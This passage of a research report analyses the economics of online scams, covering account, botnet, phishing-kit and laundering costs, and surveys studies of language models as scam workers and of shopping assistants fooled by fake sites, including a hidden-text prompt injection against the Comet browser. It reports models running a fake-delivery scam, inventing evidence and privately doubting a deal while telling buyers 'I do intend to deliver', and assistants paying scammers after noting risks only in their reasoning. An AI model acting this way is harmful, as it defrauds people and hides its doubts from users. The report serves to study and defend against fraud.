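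The scammer also needs accounts on the platforms where those people spend time. Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, so account sellers need numbers that can each receive one text. Researchers at Cambridge spent a year collecting prices from four services that rent out such numbers. The Jerusalem Post reports that a number typically cost less than 30 US cents, and Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, gives a lowest price of 8 cents. Thomas and colleagues found the same service for 20 cents in 2015, so phone checks are still cheap to pass a decade later.

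Suppliers also recover quickly. Twitter once disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them, but it did nothing to stop new registrations, and the merchants were back in business within two weeks. Google did somewhat better by blocking the internet phone services that account sellers abused most and restricting some mobile carriers, which raised the price of its accounts by 30–40%. National rules can matter more. According to the University of Cambridge, verifying a fake account for use in the United States or Britain costs almost as little as in Russia, while SIM prices and photo-identity rules make it expensive in Japan and Australia. Even there, the cost would matter mainly to somebody who needs thousands of accounts to earn a few cents from each, and hardly at all to a scammer who expects $2,000 from one victim.

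### Messages and advertisements

Cutwail's customers rented the botnet's control server and bought the infected computers separately. Thomas and colleagues put the price of a thousand infected computers at $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain, and under $10 outside the United States and Europe. Sellers claimed that North American machines were worth more because they sent spam faster. Iedemska and colleagues checked this against server records of 17 spammers and found that the most successful ones bought most of their machines in cheaper countries, such as India. The average customer had 2,500 machines online at a time. At these prices, they would cost $250 to $450 in the United States and less than $25 in the cheapest countries, plus the cost of replacing machines that drop out.

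Scammers now use text messages for much of what they once did by e-mail. In November 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people over Lighthouse, a kit for impersonating postal services, toll roads and other trusted names. According to ForkLog's summary of the lawsuit, one wave of the scam reached 330,000 texts a day. Google also alleges that Lighthouse's customers set up fake shops and advertise them through Google Ads, paying with stolen cards (Krebs on Security, 2025). A bank, a cardholder or Google then bears the cost of the advertising, and the scammer needs only an advertiser account and a card that works for a few days.

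Fake shops also have the advantage of lasting longer than other phishing sites, because people take far longer to report them, security researcher Ford Merrill told Krebs on Security. Someone who has typed a card number into a fake toll-road page may realise the mistake that evening, but someone waiting for a winter coat has no reason to complain for a week or two.

Sellers can pay others to find customers. Thomas and colleagues put the commission in the spam trade at 30–50% of each sale, which suggests that a customer ready to pay is among the most valuable things anyone in the chain can supply.

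### Fake websites

A subscription to the Lighthouse kit costs $88 for a week or $1,588 for a year, according to The Hacker News (2025). In its complaint, Google counts more than 600 templates that imitate over 400 organisations. The kit's developers maintain the templates, so a customer needs little technical skill.

ForkLog reports that Lighthouse's sellers received more than 7,000 deposits worth about $1.5 million in cryptocurrency, an average of a little over $200. Scammers using the kit took an alleged $1 billion from at least a million people over three years. On those figures, the kit cost them about 0.15% of what they stole. Investigators may have missed some of the sellers' income, and the alleged total may be wrong, but even a share ten times higher would be only 1.5%.

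Scammers treat the sites as disposable. Netcraft's *Inside the Lighthouse and Lucid PhaaS Campaigns Targeting 316 Global Brands* counts more than 17,500 web addresses that ran on Lighthouse or a related kit. Another security firm found about 25,000 addresses live in any eight-day period across the wider group of gangs. Two large Chinese companies, Tencent and Alibaba, host most of them. Other scammers pay for "bulletproof" hosting, whose sellers promise to ignore abuse complaints and resist takedowns. *A Bulletproof Business* (2026) examines how these sellers advertise on the messaging app Telegram.

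The same equipment works for almost any scam story. The largest campaign that Ma and colleagues identified included all 18 kinds of scam in their classification.

### Conversation and card payments

Scam operators mostly employ their own people to talk to victims, including many trafficked workers in South-East Asian compounds. The Lighthouse gangs claim to have more than 300 "front desk staff", who mainly help with fraud and cash-out. Ready-made text is cheap. In the studies that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, freelancers charged $2 to $4 for an English article of a few hundred words and about 25 cents for a Chinese blog post. A language model can replace these writers, but they were never a large expense.

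Card payments cost much more. To accept them, a shop needs an account with an acquiring bank, which collects the money from the buyers' banks and has to cover any chargebacks the shop doesn't pay. Thomas and colleagues found that banks protected themselves against risky merchants by charging fees of 10–20% and holding back another 20% of the takings for 30 to 90 days. If the coat seller sold 100 coats at $80, the bank would keep $800 to $1,600 of the $8,000 as its fee and hold back another $1,600, so the seller would at first receive $4,800 to $5,600. If the shop closes before the holding period ends, chargebacks may use up the money held back.

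Sellers of fake antivirus software refunded between 3% and 8.5% of sales to keep complaints below the level at which their bank would act. Few banks accept such merchants, and a seller that loses its bank can spend months looking for another.

### Mules and laundering fees

When victims pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, the scammer avoids the card fee but still has to launder the money. In a 2026 analysis republished by Asia Times, Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, identified six kinds of laundering service run by Chinese-language networks. Together, these services took in $16.1 billion from scams and other crimes in 2025.

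"Running point" brokers recruit people to rent out their bank accounts, digital wallets or accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. The brokers state openly in their advertisements that recruits will bear any legal consequences. Mule networks known as "motorcades" then pass the money through several accounts to hide where it came from. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime describes motorcades as extensions of the running-point syndicates, which take a cut of everything they move. One vendor advertises a surcharge of 30,000 yuan, about $4,220, for long-distance trips.

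The clearest price comes from "Black U" services, which sell tainted cryptocurrency, sometimes at 10–20% below the normal rate. The discount compensates the buyer for the risk that the police will trace the coins or an exchange will freeze them, and is in effect the scammer's laundering fee. These services are largely automated, and in late 2025 they cleared very large transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes. Mule networks are slower and less predictable because a person has to log in and move the money.

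Tom Keatinge, a financial-crime specialist at RUSI, attributes the fast growth of these networks to China's limits on how much money its citizens can take abroad. Wealthy people there will pay to get around the limits. A launderer can match a client who has money in China and wants it overseas with a criminal who has money overseas and needs to hide it. If both pay, the launderer can charge the criminal less.

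The $16.1 billion figure deserves some caution. The Standard reports that Chainalysis declined to give Reuters details of its method. Adding up the inflows could also count money twice if it passes from a running-point broker to a motorcade.

### How a guarantee market works

Criminals who buy from strangers risk being cheated, and they can't sue. A guarantee market reduces that risk by acting as a middleman. Each merchant leaves a deposit with the market and runs a chat group on Telegram. A buyer can pay into escrow, where the market holds the money until the merchant delivers. If the merchant doesn't deliver, the market can compensate the buyer from the deposit. Everyone pays in USDT, a cryptocurrency that Tether keeps at about one dollar, so buyers and merchants don't need a bank.

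A different criminal market gives an idea of how large deposits are. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examines exploit.in, a forum whose vendors sell software for disguising malware. When vendors break the rules, moderators close their sales threads and demand a deposit of $500 to $1,500 before reopening them. That might deter a vendor of $200 programs from cheating, but it wouldn't deter a launderer who is holding $100,000 of a client's money. For sums that large, the main deterrent has to be the prospect of losing future business. Merchants on guarantee markets collect ratings and reviews to attract that business, as honest online sellers do.

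Huione Guarantee, the largest of these markets, belonged to a Cambodian conglomerate. It opened in 2021 as a place to trade real estate and cars, according to ForkLog, and had more than 900,000 users by January 2025. SoS-VO's *Huione Guarantee Marketplace Exposed as Front for Cybercrime* reports that most of its merchants were money launderers. Others sold software for fake investment sites. Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud* also lists social-media accounts, personal and employment data, and AI tools for changing a face or voice among the goods sold there. Some merchants sold electrified shackles for use on trafficked workers.

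Robinson estimates that Huione Guarantee handled at least $31 billion in transactions before it closed in 2025. Its rival Xinbi now handles about $35 million a day. Much of this is probably victims' money being laundered, so the merchants' own income must be far smaller. Most merchants advertise on several markets, so they don't depend on any one of them. When Huione closed, its merchants kept trading elsewhere.

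The same public ledgers show payments to AI vendors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that Chainalysis found scam operations with such payments took $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. AI probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since a large operation is likely to buy more of everything.

### Is cash-out still the bottleneck?

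*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that a shortage of ways to cash out, not of stolen passwords, limits what thieves can earn. The argument starts from a US rule, Regulation E, which caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers at $50. Most banks go further and refund everything. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without trace, dishonest customers could send their own money to a secret account, deny having done it and collect a refund. Banks can't afford to allow that, so a transfer that needs only a password must be one the bank can reverse.

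The thief therefore needs a mule. In the paper's example, the thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule who believes the job is real. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, signing for a transfer that nobody can reverse. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the $9,000 back from the mule and refunds the victim. The mule has then lost the $8,100 that the thief gained. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

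Reversals seem to have been common. The paper lists five thefts from businesses and a charity, in which thieves took about $5 million and banks blocked or recovered about $4 million. Mules were also scarce. One botnet stole about 300,000 banking logins a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer, so using a year's logins would have taken about 300,000 mules. Florêncio and Herley concluded that making passwords harder to steal might not reduce the harm at all, because thieves already had far more than they could use.

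Florêncio and Herley's evidence from prices is weaker than their argument about mules. Sellers offered stolen logins for at most 5% of the account balance, and Florêncio and Herley reason that no thief would give up the other 95% if emptying the account were easy. But they also stress that many advertisements in these markets are dishonest, and that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. Logins might have been cheap because buyers expected most of them to be worthless. The argument about mules is a better reason to accept the conclusion because it doesn't depend on those prices.

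The paper covers only thefts from the bank accounts of US consumers. Much of its reasoning doesn't apply to authorised scams, because the account holder makes the payment. Like the mule in 2011, the victim believes a false story and sends money that a bank seldom refunds. Instant payments also help the scammer by leaving the bank little time to intervene. The scammer still needs a mule's account, but it only has to stay open until the first victim complains.

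Cryptocurrency removes even that requirement, since anyone can create an address without showing identification. Keeping the money is harder, because the ledger is public, exchanges can freeze accounts, and Tether can freeze its own coins. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports $4.4 billion in frozen Tether. The risk of freezing may explain why "pig butchering" scammers, who befriend victims online before selling them a fake investment, send less of their money through exchanges than they used to. Chinese-language laundering networks now handle more than 10% of these scammers' money.

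A scammer who sells tainted coins at a 10–20% discount gives up at least as much as the 10% commission in the mule example, so by that standard laundering has become no cheaper. Comparing the 80–90% the scammer keeps with the 5% that a password thief could ask exaggerates the change, because a coin is already money and a password offers only a chance of getting some. Laundering capacity, however, has grown enormously. Black U services processed their first $1 billion in 236 days, which would have taken more than 100,000 of Krebs's single-use mules at just under $10,000 each. For scams that take payment in cryptocurrency, cash-out now reduces what a scammer keeps from each payment more than it limits how many payments the scammer can collect. It could become a limit again if the number of victims grew faster than the laundering networks, and nobody knows how quickly fees would rise.

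The original argument still applies quite well to stolen cards. A Lighthouse customer can collect card numbers for a few hundred dollars, but to use one, a live operator has to add it to a mobile wallet on one of the gang's phones before the victim's one-time code expires, usually within minutes. The gangs then typically wait seven to ten days before they sell the phones or use them for fraud, and some send mules abroad to buy goods in shops.

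AI may ease one part of the bottleneck by making it easier to open accounts in false names. Florêncio and Herley thought these accounts would stay scarce because American banks wanted to see customers and their documents in person. Many exchanges and online banks now check a customer's face over video instead. The Next Web reports that a deepfake for this purpose costs about $20, takes half an hour to make, and defeats standard checks 58% of the time. If each attempt is independent, a success costs about $34 on average. The bank or exchange would still close the account after enough complaints, but a scammer could afford to replace it often.

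At these prices, conversation is by far the largest cost in the invented campaign from the previous section, and a language model could reduce it. If launderers took 15% of every payment, the campaign's twenty payers must have sent about $47,000 for the scammer to receive $40,000. If the cost of conversation fell from $20 to two cents per responder, laundering would rise from about a fifth of the scammer's costs to just over half.

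| Input | Cost | Share of the $47,000 | Basis | Can a language model or manipulated assistant replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | $20,000 | 43% | Assumption | Yes, for most of the work |
| Laundering | $7,000 | 15% | Assumption, within the reported 10–20% | No, though AI can help to open accounts in false names |
| Target data, hosting and other fixed costs | $3,100 | 7% | Assumption | Partly: a hijacked assistant could hand over its user's contacts, but hosting is still necessary |
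| Fake-site kit for a year | $1,600 | 3% | Reported price | Largely, but the saving is small |
| Message delivery | $1,000 | 2% | Assumption | Partly: a deceived assistant may bring its user to the scam without any message |
| 1,000 phone-verified accounts | $300 | 1% | Reported price, assumed number | No, because each needs a working phone number |
| Card processing | None | 0%, but 10–20% of sales for a fake shop | Reported fee | No |
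| Scammer's profit | $14,000 | 30% | Calculation | |

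## Language models as scam labour

Conversation is the largest cost in the hypothetical campaign of a million messages, and a language model can take over most of that work. Software passes each responder's message to the model, along with the scammer's instructions and a record of the chat, and sends back the model's reply. A person may still step in when a responder is ready to pay.

An assistant used as scam labour is a malicious one, and it changes h, the handling cost, from hourly wages to a charge only for the text it reads and writes. Unlike a human worker, it doesn't need sleep and isn't limited to one or two languages. Long chats become more expensive with each reply, though, because the model has to reread the history.

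The effect on q, the share of responders who pay, is harder to predict. A patient, fluent model might persuade more people than a bored worker, and a clumsy one might put them off. Researchers can measure h from a bill, but to measure q directly they would have to let a model defraud real people, so every study of persuasion uses a substitute for the payment, the victim or both.

### A free patio set with a $70 delivery fee

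*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether ten off-the-shelf models would run a common small scam. The seller lists patio furniture for free, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance through a payment app, and never delivers. The instructions described the seller's goal plainly, without the word "scam" or any trick to get around the model's safety training. If the buyer hesitated, the seller could accept $35 in advance and $35 on delivery.

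A second copy of each model played the buyer, as one of four characters. Each model held 30 conversations with each character, for a total of 1,200. In 737 of these (61%), the buyer paid in advance, usually by the third exchange.

Three of the four buyer characters were easy to persuade. In conversations where the seller followed its instructions, the credulous buyer paid 89% of the time. The "progressive" buyer, who wanted a delivery date and steady terms, paid 87% of the time. The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but did so 92% of the time, nearly always after an offer to split the fee. Only the guarded buyer, who wanted evidence that the seller was a person they could find again, usually refused, paying 21% of the time. Some sellers persuaded this buyer by inventing the evidence. Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 conversations, and the guarded buyer paid in all 16.

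| Model (120 conversations each) | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result | Seller refused or warned the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 1 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 89 | 12 | 19 | 0 |
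| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 58 | 1 | 6 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Refusal counts alone are a poor measure of how these models behaved. Opus almost never refused, but in 88 conversations it let the buyer pay on delivery, which defeats the scam. Sonnet never refused, and in 65 conversations it took the money after its private reasoning had identified a possible scam. In one of these, the reasoning included the reassurance "I do intend to deliver", though Sonnet had no furniture.

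The buyers behind these payment rates were language models, not people, and they were instructed to want the furniture and given a list of what would persuade them. The cautious buyer's instructions listed a split payment as enough to persuade it, so the 92% mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. The buyers also knew they were in a simulation, and some behaved in ways no human shopper would. When one Muse seller broke off to warn that the deal looked like a scam, the buyer dismissed the warning as a prompt injection and later paid. The experiment provides good evidence about sellers' willingness and about cost, but almost none about q.

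All 1,200 conversations cost about $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each, including the buyer's half, which a real scammer wouldn't pay for. At that rate, a scammer who gets $70 from each payer covers the cost of the conversations if one responder in about 4,700 pays. If each payer sends only $35 in advance, about one in 2,300 must pay.

When a conversation costs only 1.5 cents, other costs matter more. If a phone-verified account costs 30 cents and reaches 20 responders before the platform removes it, it adds another 1.5 cents per responder. Human labour isn't very expensive for such a short chat either. Five minutes of a worker's time at an assumed $3 an hour costs 25 cents, which one payer in 280 would cover. The model makes a difference to scams in which enough people pay to cover its costs but too few pay to cover even a low wage.

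A scammer can also pick any model that is cheap and willing, so the average of the ten models is irrelevant to them. DeepSeek, GLM, Nemotron and Qwen each cost less than half a cent per payment, compared with about 13 cents for Opus. Grok refused every time, but that protects nobody if the scammer can switch to one of those four.

### Who does the talking in a scam compound

Pig butchering, also called romance baiting, needs far longer conversations, often lasting weeks. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the South-East Asian compounds that run these scams. The interviewees included 115 low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

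The researchers worked out who did what in one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. They used insiders' accounts, including floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched, and staffing data that personnel managers confirmed. They found that 87% of the staff did the conversational work of finding targets and winning their trust, mostly from scripts. The remaining 13% handled the final investment pitch, management, technology and laundering. These shares come from a single division, and other compounds may divide the work differently.

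From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish their writing, translate, and draft replies to victims. Nobody described a model that ran the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model.

Insiders across the study also said that senior staff take over when it is time to ask for money, because a mistake then wastes weeks of work. This limits how far h can fall. Suppose 5% of responders reach a senior closer, whose time costs $200 per target. This adds $10 to the average cost per responder, so even with a free model, h would be at least $10, far above two cents.

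### A seven-day test with 22 people

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could win trust as well as a person could. Each of 22 volunteers spent a week chatting on WhatsApp with two strangers, believing that both were human. One was a person trained for six hours in methods from scammers' playbooks. The other was a language model, running in software that paced its replies and kept notes on earlier chats. On the seventh day, each partner recommended a harmless phone app, and the researchers recorded who installed it.

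Gressel and colleagues report that 46% of the 22 volunteers (about ten) installed the app the model recommended, and 18% (about four) installed the one the human recommended. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, and about 18% of the time if nobody installed both. The model recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have declined the human's request because they didn't want a puzzle game.

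Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending $2,000. The volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the study leaves out the first few messages, when most real targets drop out. The human partners lacked the months of practice a compound worker has. The 46% figure is therefore useless as an estimate of q, and the ratio of 46 to 18 isn't much better.

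The evidence on trust is stronger. The volunteers rated the model higher on standard trust questionnaires, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. They also typically sent it 70–80% of their messages. A few grew suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them dismissed their suspicions, even when the model forgot a name or introduced itself twice. The model's advantage may have come less from charm than from always showing interest and nearly always being available, which a worker with dozens of chats open can't do.

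### Phishing e-mails and synthetic voices

Studies of phishing involve far more people, but they measure an earlier stage. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on about 7,700 employees of a German university, run as part of its security training. For some employees, small open models searched the web for public information about the person and wrote an e-mail to match, such as an invitation to a conference in their field. Of those employees, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with 3.7% of those sent a generic e-mail written by a model and 4.1% of those sent one written by a person.

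Among similar people, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of roughly one and a half to two, less than the near-tripling the researchers conclude. Their comparison overstates the effect because personalised e-mails could go only to people with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any, who clicked less on everything. The lower estimate uses the 600 people with public information who received generic e-mails. About 7% of them clicked on the model's version and 5% on the human one.

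A senior researcher, allowed seven minutes per target, got 24 of 99 people to click, a much higher rate than the models achieved. If that researcher's time is worth $30 an hour, each click cost about $14. The models' e-mails cost three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The models are therefore better value for a scammer who wants many responders and doesn't mind which ones.

Even at three cents each, personalising the million messages in the invented campaign would add $30,000 to its cost. When a human conversation costs $20, the scammer keeps $20 per responder after handling, so the number of responders would have to rise to 2.5 times its original level to cover the added cost. When a conversation costs two cents, the scammer keeps almost $40 per responder, and a rise to about 1.75 times is enough. If replies to scams rise as clicks did in the trial, and q stays the same, personalisation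 would lose money with human workers but could turn a profit with models, because cheaper conversations make it worth spending more to attract each responder.

The models in this trial were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the staff had been warned that phishing e-mails were coming, so a better-equipped scammer could probably do better. An older experiment, whose results were first released in 2024, also suggests this. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), personalised e-mails from the leading models of the time drew clicks from 54% of recipients. Human experts' e-mails also got 54%, and the control group's click rate was 12%. These percentages are rough because the trial had only 101 volunteers in four groups, and the models tested have long been superseded.

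The public worries most about scams that target older people. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that AI-written e-mails compromised 11% of 108 senior volunteers, about a dozen people. That is about three times the click rate in the Chicago experiment, but the two groups received different e-mails in different circumstances, so the comparison does not show that AI caused the difference.

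In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found model-written e-mails less suspicious than real phishing e-mails from a public archive, and the more personal ones raised the least suspicion. Such opinions are easier to collect than clicks, but they may not predict them, because people rating e-mails for a study have nothing to lose and aren't rushing through an inbox.

Research on voice calls also has not measured whether people obey an AI caller. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance at separating AI-generated scam calls from human recordings. They took hesitations and breathing as signs of a person, and flat delivery as a sign of a machine. An earlier study, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), found that voice agents could carry out the steps of common phone scams, but it left out the problem of convincing the victim. The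 best evidence on obedience is still the Chicago experiment, in which the callers were human.

### Advice to fraudsters

The British government's AI Security Institute reached a more reassuring result. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models questions a would-be criminal might ask about romance scams, impersonating company executives, and identity theft, from planning to avoiding detection. They graded 20,088 responses on how usable they were and how much they added to what a web search would find.

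Of the responses, 88.5% were refusals or too generic to use, and only 5.6% contained material ready for use in a fraud. That figure rose to 22.5% for models whose safety training had been deliberately removed. The models gave more help with innocent-sounding questions than with openly criminal ones, but still not much.

This is consistent with Squire's results because Mai and colleagues tested the model as an adviser to someone learning to run scams, while Squire tested it as a worker for an experienced scammer. Squire's instructions supplied the whole scheme, and the model only had to chat about patio furniture. In the campaign equation, good advice would lower F, the fixed costs of getting started, while labour lowers h. A scam compound that has its own playbooks and training courses has little use for the advice.

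A request to explain fraud gives a model different warning signs from a request to write a scammer's messages. A question about avoiding detection sounds criminal by itself, but "I can deliver on Saturday" doesn't. Most messages in a romance scam would be kind if the sender were real. A model that refuses to explain fraud may therefore still write thousands of them, particularly if its instructions describe a dating service.

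### What AI companies have found

The companies that run the models can see some of how criminals use them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the criminals the company had banned were mostly fitting AI into their existing routines instead of designing new ones. A Cambodian network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) is one example. Its members used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages and forge documents. They also used it to make job advertisements that promised flights, meals and visas to human "chatters", which suggests that the models had not replaced the network's workers.

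OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, using both hand-typed prompts and an automated chatbot. OpenAI thinks the agency defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

The most automated case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were personas played by Anthropic's model, Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, whom the apps charged to keep chatting. The studio also paid real people, roughly one for every three personas, to appear in the same feed. They made the video calls and followed users back on social media, which the model couldn't do. Because the apps sold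 the conversation itself, the studio didn't need the senior closers whom the compounds rely on to persuade people to make one large payment. Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost.

The case also allows a rough check of the insiders' claim that trafficked workers are cheaper than models. The personas sent each person up to 94 messages over the two weeks. At the rate for Squire's conversations, roughly a fifth of a cent per message, 94 messages would cost about 19 cents. Suppose a compound spends $15 a day to keep a worker who manages 30 conversations. Each conversation then costs 50 cents a day, or $7 over two weeks. Even if long conversation histories made the model's messages several times more expensive than Squire's, the model would still be much cheaper. The insiders were speaking in 2024 and 2025, and cheap models have probably made their claim out of date, although a syndicate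 that already holds its workers captive may be slow to change.

Further cuts in the price of generated text should matter more for romance scams than for short ones. The conversation in a short scam already costs less than the account it runs on, but cheaper text would let a romance scammer spend months on somebody with only a slight chance of paying.

These reports are a poor guide to how common such operations are. Each company can report only the misuse it detects on its own models, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable. Scammers who run open models on rented computers don't appear in any of these reports, and they have no account that the model's developer could ban.

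### Do AI tools raise scammers' income?

Blockchain records cover more operations than the companies' case studies do. According to ForkLog's summary of the Chainalysis figures, scam operations that paid AI vendors took in $3.2 million overall, compared with $719,000 for the rest. They also earned $4,838 a day, compared with $518, and received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89.

The Next Web interprets these numbers as the same kind of operation reaching more people and converting more of them, but the data can't show a higher conversion rate because they don't include the number of people contacted. Dividing daily income by daily transfers gives $138 per transfer with AI and $133 without, so the operations with AI links got more payments of about the same size. Those amounts are suspiciously low compared with the same firm's average scam loss of $2,764, reported by Investment Executive.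 The daily figures may be medians, which would make the similarity between the two groups more reliable than the amounts.

More payments could mean that AI made the operations more productive, or that busy operations are more likely to buy AI. The second explanation alone is enough to produce the whole gap. In a hypothetical group of 100 scam operations, 16 are large and take $5 million each, and 84 are small and take $500,000 each. If 12 of the large ones and eight of the small ones bought AI tools that did nothing, the buyers would average $3.2 million and the others $725,000, almost exactly what Chainalysis found.

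Such a bias is likely because Chainalysis began with known scammers and looked for those who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. The more an operation buys, the more chances investigators have to spot such a purchase. The tools also include software for deepfakes and face swaps, so the gap doesn't reflect only the use of language models to converse with victims.

Another flaw could instead make the comparison understate the benefit of AI. Scammers who use a free chatbot or pay for one by card leave no record of it on a blockchain, so they end up in the group "without" AI. If the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied are typical, many people in that group use ChatGPT every day. Any benefit from AI would then raise the income of both groups and shrink the difference between them.

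A better test would follow each operation from before its first AI purchase to some months after, and compare it with operations of the same size that bought later. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because a gang might buy AI tools in the same month that it rents another floor and brings in fifty more workers. But if income rose while the number of workers stayed the same, the rise would be hard to explain without the tools.

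## Assistants that pay scammers on a user's behalf

Scams have traditionally depended on a person deciding to pay. When an assistant does the shopping, the scammer only has to deceive the software. In the campaign equation, the assistant becomes the responder, and q is the share of assistants that pay. The handling cost h falls to almost nothing because the assistant completes the checkout by itself.

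A deceived assistant pays a fake shop for something its user wanted, such as a coat. If an assistant is hijacked, it may pay for something its user never asked for.

### The Comet tests of 2025

In 2025 the security company Guardio tried three attacks on Comet, the AI company Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes one in which researchers used a website-building tool to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked the assistant to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the assistant refused or left the checkout to the user. In others it filled in the saved address and card number and completed the order without asking.

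In the second test, the researchers sent an e-mail that claimed to come from the bank Wells Fargo and linked to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link and helped the user log in there. In the third, the user asked Comet to fetch some blood-test results. The page had a fake CAPTCHA, and hidden text beside it told the assistant that it could solve the CAPTCHA itself by pressing a button. Comet pressed the button and downloaded a file, which the researchers had made harmless.

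Comet was deceived in the first two tests. The third is harder to classify because planted text is usually a means of hijacking, but it was closer to deception. The text lied about how to reach results the user had requested, and Comet was still trying to get them when it pressed the button. A barrier that only blocked commands might not have stopped the attack.

Guardio didn't publish success rates, so the tests prove only that these failures could happen.

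### 363 rebuilt scam sites

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) supplies the missing rates for deception. Real scam sites disappear quickly, and an assistant tested on one could send real money to a criminal, so the team rebuilt 363 reported scam sites on their own computers. The sites included fake shops, investment platforms, rental listings and prize claims, in 26 languages. The researchers also built 53 legitimate sites the same way for comparison.

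Each task started with the assistant already on a site and given an ordinary request, such as booking a rental or buying a course. An assistant counted as deceived if it took the last step the scammer needed, which could be paying, logging in or giving access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Six models each attempted 377 tasks on the scam sites, for 2,262 runs in total. The scam succeeded in 492 runs (22%), and in another 75% the assistant stopped and warned the user.

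| Model | Deceived, all scam sites | Deceived, goods or services that never arrive | Recognised the scam when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 16% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 24% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 33% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 49% | 98% |

The models completed between 94% and 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so the ones that avoided more scams weren't just failing at everything. Several of the six are the cheaper, faster models in their makers' ranges. Wu and colleagues didn't test the strongest models, which might do better.

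Assistants went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, compared with 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or wallet access. When the user's own request included a password or a recovery phrase, they never submitted it. In practice, the two kinds of scam overlap, because paying a fake shop by card also gives it the card number, as happened when Comet paid one.

The largest Zelle banks refunded unauthorised fraud far more often than scams in which the customer authorised the payment. If banks treat an assistant's payment as the user's own, victims are less likely to get a refund in the cases where assistants are least careful than in those where they are most careful.

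### Seeing the problem and paying anyway

Many of the deceived assistants had noticed that something was wrong. In 220 of the 492 runs (45%), the assistant mentioned a specific risk on the site before it took the final step. One observed that the site wanted a 200-rouble fee to release a 100-rouble bonus, but still paid it. Another questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site's terms said wouldn't count towards the rent, but still sent it. In 164 of those 220 runs, the concern appeared only in the assistant's reasoning, so a user who read just its messages would have missed it.

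The assistants that voiced a concern and carried on usually gave the user's request as their reason. Those that stopped often cited the same request but said it didn't cover the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. A model's stated reason may not be what drove its decision, but the disagreement about how much a request permits is real. Somebody who asks for a flat at up to $200 has agreed to a price, but not to sending a deposit to a stranger.

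Wu and colleagues also asked the models to look around the same sites and judge whether each one was legitimate. The models then identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the ones that had deceived them, and wrongly labelled at most 9% of the legitimate sites as scams. But asking whether a site is legitimate invites suspicion, so the result doesn't prove that the models had recognised the same scams while they were shopping.

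A much smaller prompt had nearly the same effect. For three of the models, the researchers added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the assistant to check before paying. Deception fell from about 25% to about 1% overall, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. Telling the models that their payments were real and irreversible lowered deception by only one percentage point, which counts against the idea that they had paid because they thought the money was pretend.

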